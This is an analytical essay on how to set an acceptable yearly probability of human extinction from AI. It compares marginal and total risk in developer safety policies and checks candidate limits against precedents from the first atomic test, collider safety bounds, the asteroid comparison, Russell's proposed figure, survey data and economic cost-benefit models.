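The first row fits Miller's remark about a pause. If every developer claimed the same allowance, as in the last row, expected deaths would be about 41 million a year and the chance of extinction within a century would be 39%. The commenter's figure of 800,000 expected deaths is for one model, and the total depends on the number of models, which the proposal doesn't specify.

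### Counting only what one developer adds

Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline a developer chooses. The marginal risk of all AI systems together is p compared with a world that has no modern AI, but the marginal risk of one more model may be close to zero if rivals have already released similar ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify their baseline. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between a fixed historical standard and a marginal one.

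Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies refer to marginal risk relative to competitors in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

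There is a reasonable case for counting only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models already pose. If a terrorist can already use a rival's unprotected model, expensive safeguards on a second one may save nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. But the first argument assumes that terrorists know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt these assumptions and point out that a company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it.

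The post *marginal risk is bs* estimates that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter challenged this estimate with a model in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to build such an AI decides the outcome, and all developers are equally likely to be first.

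| Number of developers | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 |

As the commenter pointed out, the third developer adds much less than a third of the risk. The commenter still called the scenario terrible, and agreed with the post that such a calculation leaves out possible coordination between developers. It also leaves most of the risk unassigned. Each of the three developers can treat the other two as given and truthfully report that it adds 2.9 percentage points. These reports add up to 8.6 points, while the chance of extinction is 89.3%, so no developer takes responsibility for the other 80.6 points.

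Meta's policy has a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues quote its test for the highest level of risk: whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. If two models could each help terrorists carry out the same attack, neither uniquely enables it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

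This gap nearly disappears when the risks are small and independent. If ten developers each add 10<sup>−7</sup>, their marginal risks add up almost exactly to the total of 10<sup>−6</sup>. The remaining danger is that the baseline moves. Suppose each release is allowed to add 10<sup>−7</sup> to the yearly risk, and every released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. With 50 releases a year, the yearly risk could rise by 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> in the first year and by 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> over ten years without any release breaking its limit. A developer whose next model would add too much risk could also reach the same level through several smaller releases.

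The better argument for using marginal risk is that a careful developer may lower the total risk. Suppose the third developer in the commenter's model has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, compared with 10% for the others. Joining the race then lowers the chance of extinction from 86.4% to 76.1%, because the third developer may finish before a more careless rival. Its own AI still accounts for 16.5 of those 76.1 percentage points.

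Anthropic makes an argument of this kind. In version 3 of its safety policy, released in February 2026, it stopped implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, agree that the problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

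The argument works only if the developer is more careful than its rivals and they would continue if it stopped. Every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Other industries rarely accept such reasoning. An aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. European transport regulators also use a comparative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

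Marginal risk can therefore help a developer decide what to do while its rivals continue. It can't replace a limit on p, because every developer could meet a limit on marginal risk while total risk kept rising.

### What current policies and proposals count

Koessler and colleagues report that in the Seoul commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks "posed by a model or system". These thresholds apply per model. The European Union's AI Act goes slightly further for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, but the overall risk still covers only that system.

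*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments of the most advanced models but leave the methods largely undefined. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Code of Practice seems to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but it is less clear whether they may do so when choosing other safeguards.

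Anthropic now assesses risk across the whole company, in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models, and internal-only models if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must explain how it compares with its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report gives both absolute and marginal risk.

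| Policy or proposal | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | One model or system | Not specified |
| Meta's policy | One model | What would happen without that model |
| Anthropic's policy | All the company's released models and some internal ones | Absolute risk, with marginal risk as a possible justification |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | One model and the conditions of its release | A world without AI |
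| Campos and colleagues | All AI systems, per unit of time | Absolute risk |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) aims to make companies' limits on misuse comparable by estimating the expected harm that AI adds compared with a world without it. That baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a dangerous model, so it fits p better than a comparison with rivals. But the proposal assesses each model separately, and someone would have to combine the results. Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem how to measure risk so that results are comparable between companies and also show a build-up across the industry. None of the policies and proposals in the table sets a number for the total risk of extinction from all developers.

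### A rule for choosing the unit

The worldwide limit should be set per year first, because everyone is exposed to the total risk. It should then be divided among units that regulators can count and developers can't easily multiply. The developer-year, which covers everything one company does in a year, meets these conditions best. It includes models that the company uses internally, and a company can't raise its allowance by giving one model two names. If ten developers share a worldwide limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> per year equally, the limit is 10<sup>−7</sup> per developer-year before any reserve for shared causes. Anyone who publishes the developer limit should include the number of developers and recalculate the limit when that number changes.

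Multiplying a proposed limit by the number of units in the world gives the total risk it permits. If that total is above the worldwide limit, the proposed limit is too loose, and if it is above 1, the proposed limit doesn't constrain the total risk at all. The permitted total also shouldn't rise when the number of units doubles but the danger stays the same. A limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> per release fails this second check, because a developer can double its permitted risk by splitting one release into two.

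## Check the result against limits proposed for extinction itself

An analyst who has derived a limit from reactors or aircraft can check it against the few limits proposed for human extinction itself. Some apply to a single experiment and others to a year, so the analyst has to convert them before comparing them with p.

Few people have proposed a numerical limit on the risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes five cases in which researchers asked whether their own field might cause a global disaster, and finds a proposed limit in only three. In the other two, the researchers didn't put a number on the risk they would accept. Biologists who combined DNA from different organisms in the 1970s paused some experiments, then agreed on strict guidelines and a ban on the most dangerous work. Astronomers still disagree about whether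 to send messages to possible alien civilisations.

### Three in a million before the first atomic test

During the Second World War, some scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck's 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

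Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, denied in 1976 that any such probability existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The project's technical report on the danger supports Bethe. It argues from established physics that the reaction could not sustain itself, and gives neither a probability nor results from which to calculate one. But it mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the analysis allowed for, and recommends further work.

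Bethe's objection is to the estimate of the risk and doesn't affect the limit, because someone can refuse to accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world even if the true chance is zero. Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and apparently never disputed it, so Kent infers that Compton regarded 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> as roughly the most he could accept. But the calculated risk came out just below the limit, which is suspicious because the technical report contains no such calculation. Compton may have guessed both numbers together.

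AI Impacts multiplies Compton's limit by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion to get about 7,000 expected deaths. With today's population, the figure would be about 25,000. Compton accepted this level of risk during a war against Nazi Germany, although he also told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". A project with less at stake would have a weaker case for taking the same risk.

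Compton's limit also applies to only one test. If the first explosion left the atmosphere intact, a second bomb of the same size would almost certainly do so too, since the physics would be the same. Spread over a century, the limit is 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year. AI developers can't rely on a first success like this, because a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

### What the collider physicists called safe

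Kent proposed his limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> a year in response to the dispute over Brookhaven's collider. In the same dispute, some physicists gave probabilities that they were willing to call safe. Busza and colleagues based their bounds on the Moon, and Dar and colleagues based theirs on exploding stars. Both sets of bounds depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

| Group and case | Original bound, ten-year run | Revised bound, ten-year run | Latest bound per year |
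|---|---|---|---|
| Busza, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Busza, more cautious | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Busza, most cautious | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Dar, sudden destruction | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | – | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Dar, destruction over up to a billion years | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | – | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

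(AI Impacts translates the revised 10<sup>−5</sup> as "one in ten thousand", but that was the original bound. The revised one is one in 100,000.)

Busza and colleagues claimed, and then withdrew, a "comfortable margin of error" for both of their more cautious cases. The public argument for the collider did not change when they revised the paper. As Kent understands it, the US government had approved the experiments partly based on the original version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

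Dar and colleagues called their main bound "safe and stringent" and added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. The bound doesn't support the second claim, because it allows a risk of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per ten-year run. Five hundred million years is 50 million such runs, and 50 million × 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 1, so the bound is consistent with the collider probably destroying the Earth in that time.

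In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed how physicists could have found one in 10,000 comfortable:

1. If disaster at the collider were almost certain, natural collisions would have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon during its lifetime.
2. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e<sup>−10,000</sup>, which is practically zero. Since the Moon is still there, disaster can't be almost certain.
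3. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one. The Moon would have survived with probability e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%.

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance of one. Rejecting a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three strangelets, which would weaken the original bound to three in 10,000.

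Physicists can sometimes set much tighter upper bounds on a risk. Busza and colleagues also considered whether a collision could make empty space collapse into a different state, and put the probability below 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>, because cosmic rays have collided many times without causing it. Calculations can therefore sometimes support a limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> or even 10<sup>−22</sup>. AI Impacts is sceptical of the 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> bound because nobody would have survived such a collapse here to observe it.

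Neither group set a limit before calculating the risk, and Dar and colleagues called their result safe only afterwards. Kent recommends that society agree on acceptable bounds well before any risky experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. By that standard, the bounds in the table are poor precedents for a limit on AI, because they reflect what the physicists could show about the risk, and nobody had decided in advance what level would be acceptable.

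### The asteroid test

Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a test that does set a limit independently of the experiment. It compares an artificial risk of extinction with the risk from a large asteroid. Kent gives the reasoning:

1. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a yearly probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>.
2. The impact would very probably cause mass extinctions, and humans might be among the species that died out. Allowing a factor of ten for the chance that they would survive gives 10<sup>−9</sup>.
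3. An artificial risk is acceptable if it is below 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. In a stricter version, it must be very small compared with 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The most cautious Busza bound fails this test by a factor of 1,000. Dar's main bound, at 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, fails by a factor of two, though it would pass if every such impact killed everyone.

The test compares artificial risk with natural risk, as does the limit derived from 0.1% of the background risk of extinction. But the test allows an artificial risk as large as the natural one, whereas the American nuclear goals allow only a thousandth of it. A thousandth of the asteroid rate is 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is a reasonable way to put a number on "very small compared with".

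Kent rejects the test because one risk, however large, doesn't justify imposing another that people could easily avoid. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would still get little sympathy for arguing that these deaths were barely noticeable among all the others. The same objection applies to the American nuclear goals.

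Kent adds that asteroid strikes might be avoidable, since engineers are considering ways to prevent them. If a defence system removed nine-tenths of the risk, the test's limit would fall from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−10</sup>, even though AI would be no more dangerous than before.

Because of these objections, passing the test doesn't show that a risk is acceptable, but the test's limit can still serve as a warning level. A government that thinks it is worth spending money to reduce a 10<sup>−9</sup> risk from asteroids can't consistently dismiss a larger risk from AI as negligible. Kent himself acknowledges that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

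### The criterion for Martian samples

Planners of missions to bring rocks back from Mars use a criterion of one in a million for the chance of releasing unsterilised Martian material on Earth, in case it contains living organisms. The criterion limits the chance of an escape, although people sometimes cite it as a limit on a threat to the whole planet. Humanity would die out only if the escaped material also contained an organism that could survive here, spread everywhere and kill everyone. If the chance of that were one in a million, the criterion would permit an extinction probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> per mission. The target for large releases from a reactor also limits the chance of a release rather than the chance of the deaths that could follow.

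### Russell's one in 100 million

The best-known limit proposed for AI comes from Stuart Russell, who testified on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Russell said that the risk of extinction from AI should be similar to or lower than the risk humanity already faces from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year as reasonable (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). In April 2026 the judge told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction scenarios in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

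Russell's figure of 10<sup>−8</sup> a year gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over a century and 83 expected deaths a year. Ten-kilometre asteroids hit the Earth at the same rate, so the figure is close to the asteroid test, and Kent's objection to that test also applies to it. If only one such impact in ten would kill everyone, the figure is ten times looser than the test.

Russell also argued from nuclear power in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He said that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His limit for extinction is therefore 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown.

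At a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell gave the tolerable meltdown rate as one in a million a year, ten times higher than before, but again put the limit for extinction at one in 100 million, according to The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. This suggests that the limit is based on the asteroid comparison and that the meltdown rate is mainly an illustration.

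Both meltdown rates are far stricter than the American core damage target of 10<sup>−4</sup> per reactor-year. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors just met that target, severe core damage would occur about once every 23 years. At one in ten million per reactor-year, it would occur about once every 23,000 years. The table applies Russell's two factors to each possible starting point.

| Tolerable rate of accidents | p if extinction must be 10 times rarer | p if 100 times rarer |
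|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−7</sup>, Russell's interview | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 10<sup>−6</sup>, Russell's Munich talk | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10<sup>−5</sup>, American target for large early releases | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 10<sup>−4</sup>, American target for core damage | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |

Russell's limit therefore becomes a thousand times looser if it starts from the actual American target. It rises to between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> a year, or 83,000 to 8,300 expected deaths a year. Justifying a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> from the core damage target requires arguing that extinction should be 10,000 times rarer than a meltdown.

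That is easy to argue, because the factors of 10 and 100 are very small compared with the difference in harm. If the limit allowed the same expected deaths from extinction as from meltdowns, a factor of 10 would imply that a meltdown kills 830 million people, and a factor of 100 would imply that it kills 83 million. For a meltdown that kills 100 people, equal expected deaths at Russell's rate of one in ten million would give p = 10<sup>−7</sup> × 100 / 8.3 billion = 1.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, almost the same as Kent's limit. Russell starts from a reactor target that is too strict and then tightens it too little for extinction, so the two errors partly cancel.

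Russell has given different figures for how far AI exceeds the limit. In the interview he said that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but in Munich he put the gap at ten million. The larger figure comes from dividing a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which some company heads acknowledge, by the yearly limit of 10<sup>−8</sup>. But the one in ten has no stated period. If it covers a century, it is roughly 10<sup>−3</sup> a year, which is 100,000 times the limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> and a million times a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>, matching the figures in the interview.

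Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has suggested a far higher limit. AI Impacts quotes him as writing that it "might be as high as" 2% if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 166 million expected deaths. Spread over a century, it is about 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, 20,000 times Russell's limit. But Aaronson was giving the highest risk he himself might accept for a particular benefit, whereas Russell was describing what people in general would tolerate.

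### What 933 Australians would accept

Russell offered no survey to show what the human race would accept, but researchers at the University of Queensland have put similar questions to 933 Australians. The psychologist Michael Noetel reports the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) identifies the technical report as the *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025*, dated 26 November 2025.

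In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts a passenger's risk of dying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. On the expected-deaths reading, p = 150 / 8.3 billion = 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The airlines' average of 198 deaths a year gave 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

The result is less than twice Russell's limit, but this is partly a coincidence. If people flew twice as much and each flight stayed as safe, deaths would rise to 300 a year and p would double to 3.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The respondents may also have been thinking of their own safety. On the individual-risk reading, p would be one person's yearly risk, which is 6.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> at Noetel's rate for somebody who takes two flights a year.

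Noetel writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above aviation's, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. The article doesn't show the calculation, but its other figures make it possible to work backwards:

1. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 4.5 million.
2. The lower figure is about 1,640 deaths a day. Noetel compares the risk to five Dreamliner crashes a day, which would mean about 330 people on each aircraft, so the comparison fits the 4,000-fold gap.
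3. Noetel also says that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. If a catastrophe meant extinction, spreading 2% over 75 years would give 2.2 million expected deaths a year, and 12% would give 13 million.
4. Dividing these by 150 gives gaps of about 15,000 and 89,000, which are three to four times larger than the published ones.

The likely explanation is that the forecasts include catastrophes with survivors. If the 4,000-fold gap corresponds to 2% and the 30,000-fold gap to 12%, the average catastrophe would kill about 27% of humanity in the first case and 34% in the second. The published gaps therefore measure expected deaths from AI catastrophes of various sizes, and an analyst shouldn't use them as the gap between p and the probability of extinction.

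When the survey asked directly about catastrophe, half of the respondents said they would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Up to half might therefore accept a risk of 1% or more. If exactly half would, at least 44% of the sample must both accept that risk and expect AI to match aviation's safety. Spread over a century, a 1% risk of extinction is 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, more than 5,000 times the limit that airline-level safety implies.

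People can hold both views without contradiction if they expect ordinary AI products to be as safe as aircraft but would make an exception for an enormous benefit. They may also struggle to picture a probability as small as 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or may imagine a catastrophe that most people survive. Eighty per cent would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, but preferring 0.5% to 5% doesn't mean that they would tolerate 0.5%. The survey is good evidence that most Australians want strict safety standards, but it is poor evidence for any particular value of p.

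### Where the derived limits fall

Of these figures, Russell's one in 100 million is the most useful for checking the result, because it is a yearly limit on extinction from AI and needs no conversion. The table compares it with limits derived from other industries.

| Precedent and reading | Resulting p per year | Compared with Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public, individual risk | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 times looser |
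| American nuclear accident objective, individual risk | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 50 times looser |
| EPA's lifetime cancer goal, individual risk | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | about the same |
| Hong Kong's F-N cut-off | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10 times stricter |
| British F-N line, extended at a slope of −1 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | about 8,000 times stricter |

The loosest results are the hardest to reconcile with Compton's figure. At 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, AI would create as much risk every 11 days as Compton would accept in total. At 8.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, the result derived from all of an aircraft's failure conditions together, it would do so every 30 hours. Anyone who proposes a limit that loose has to explain why AI developers may take such a risk continually when Compton would take it only once, to build a bomb in wartime.

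The agreement between Russell, the asteroid test and the Australian survey is weaker support than it seems, because Russell and the asteroid test both rely on how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the survey figure depends on how many people fly. The check is therefore more useful for finding limits that are too loose than for rejecting strict ones. A limit of 10<sup>−12</sup> would satisfy Russell and pass the asteroid test, but Kent would still consider it a thousand times too high.

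## Decide how benefits and the cost of safety enter

Even when a limit passes these checks, the regulators' reasons for choosing the original may not hold for AI. The absence of some of those reasons would make the limit stricter, though people who raise this objection usually mean that it should be looser because AI's benefits are larger.

### What the original numbers balanced

The American nuclear goals compare a reactor's risk with the risk of generating the same electricity by competing technologies, such as coal, rather than with having no electricity. Under the same test, a dangerous AI system would get credit only for benefits that safer technology could not deliver. If specialised medical AI could find most of the same cures, the developer of a more dangerous general system could claim credit only for the remaining cures.

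Other precedents set limits for people who are paid to take a risk, such as workers in Britain, or who choose to take it, such as airline passengers. These limits are too loose for AI because most people would have no say in the risk.

British limits also come with a duty to keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Copying only the limit would let developers stop reducing the risk at the highest level a regulator would ever tolerate.

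### An ALARP calculation

Under ALARP, a developer who already meets the limit must still adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. For extinction, the yearly gain in money is

gain = V × N × Δp

where V is the value of preventing one death and Δp is the reduction in p. American agencies set V at about $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* With N = 8.3 billion, V × N is $83 quadrillion, so lowering p by one in a million for a year is worth $83 billion.

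Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves p, and a regulator calls a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the gain.

| p before the measure | Gain per year | Cost divided by gain | Must the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | $4.2 trillion | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | $42 billion | 0.02 | Yes |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | $415 million | 2.4 | Yes |
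| 10<sup>−9</sup> | $42 million | 24 | No |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | $42,000 | 24,000 | No |

The duty to adopt this measure ends at a p of about 2.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. A measure that halved p for only $1 million a year would be compulsory down to 2.4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. ALARP therefore gives no fixed value of p, because the stopping point depends on how cheaply developers can buy more safety. (Counting future lives as Kent does would lower both stopping points ten million times.)

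The calculation also shows why British regulators can call a one-in-a-million annual risk of death "broadly acceptable" near a chemical works but shouldn't say the same of an equal risk of extinction. If the works has 1,000 neighbours, removing that risk entirely would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, worth $10,000 a year. Removing the same individual risk from everyone on Earth would be worth $83 billion a year.

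The $10 million is an American figure, and a world average would be lower. If it were $1 million, the stopping points would be ten times higher. The formula also fails for large risks. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual American output per person of about $85,000.

Jones models how much people would give up to reduce the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even with no value placed on future generations. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. It can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

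If the safety measure is a delay, its cost includes whatever people lose by waiting for AI's benefits. Those could be very large, so some economists and philosophers start by asking how much risk the benefits would justify.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

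A year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% annual chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they value each year of life more relative to further growth. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the risk then cancels the gain. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would already be 12%, and society should never use the AI.

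How long society should use the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should use the AI for 40 years at γ = 1, during which consumption would grow 55-fold and the total risk would reach 33%. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

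A second model treats extinction as a one-off risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. "Infinite" means that AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
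| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even the lowest figure, 1.9%, equals 1.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year when spread over a century, 19,000 times Russell's limit. The row for γ = 2 shows where such large numbers come from:

1. Because a year of life is worth six years' consumption, today's well-being is 6 on a scale that can never go above 7, however rich people become.
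2. Infinite consumption would raise it from 6 to 7. People whose consumption would otherwise never grow would accept a risk of 1/7, or 14%, in return.
3. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once later gains are discounted. This halves the tolerable risk to 7.1%.
4. Halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, because people live to enjoy more of it. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, and faster growth adds a few points.

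Longer life has such a large effect because the ceiling in step 1 doesn't limit it. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and almost any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

The monetary value of life matters as much as γ. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare faster growth with a one-off risk of extinction. They find tolerable risks of 5.5% to 91% at γ = 1, but only 1.4 to 13 in a million at γ = 2. Jones's figure for γ = 2 and 10% growth is thousands of times higher. This is because Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that, at γ = 2, a year of life today is worth about 47,000 years' consumption instead of six. Nobody values life that highly in ordinary safety decisions, so their result is weak support for a strict limit.

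### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist.

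The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching:

1. Without superintelligence, an average person has 40 years left.
2. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years.
3. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 whenever x is below 97.1%.

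If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%. Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the first cut-off from 97% to 44%.

These figures are break-even points for life expectancy, but launching just below them isn't necessarily the best choice, because people could wait while researchers make AI safer. In his next model, Bostrom calculates the best time to launch. Waiting exposes people to a 2.5% yearly chance of dying first, but safety research keeps lowering the risk of the launch. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%. If research removes 90% a year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 1%.

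Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before full release. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, partly because a badly run pause could do harm. He also leaves future generations for later work.

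### People who were not asked

Unlike a surgical patient, who agrees to the operation, most people exposed to an AI launch would not have been asked. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that society's decision-makers judge whether the benefits justify it. By that standard, an AI company can publish a calculation like Bostrom's but can't use it to approve its own launch.

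People would also disagree if someone did ask them. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption. For them, a 1% risk is as bad as losing 2.5% of their consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. For someone with twice the average, the same risk is as bad as losing 13%, so the gain is too small. Bostrom finds that the old, sick and poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. But people don't always favour what would lengthen their own lives. Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls hurrying AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). And although a 33% risk is acceptable for 20 more years of life under Bostrom's formula, half of the Australians surveyed refused even a 1% risk in return for 20 more years and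 a solution to climate change.

A launch can also pass a test based on averages even if few people would think it fair to those it killed. Bostrom notes that the risk could be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people, about eight billion, would pass the simplest test, because the survivors' 1,400 years of life would bring the average to 42.

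People who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, so the lack of consent doesn't by itself favour waiting. Both choices affect people other than those making them, but a delay at least leaves the decision open for the people who survive it.

### What waiting would cost

The highest tolerable risks come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a safe version were available later, launching today would gain only the years in between. Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, and γ is 2. Putting a delay into Jones's second model changes the answer as follows:

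| Alternative to launching now | Largest risk worth taking now |
|---|---|
| Never launching | 29% |
| A safe launch in ten years | 5.8% |
| A safe launch in one year | 0.6% |

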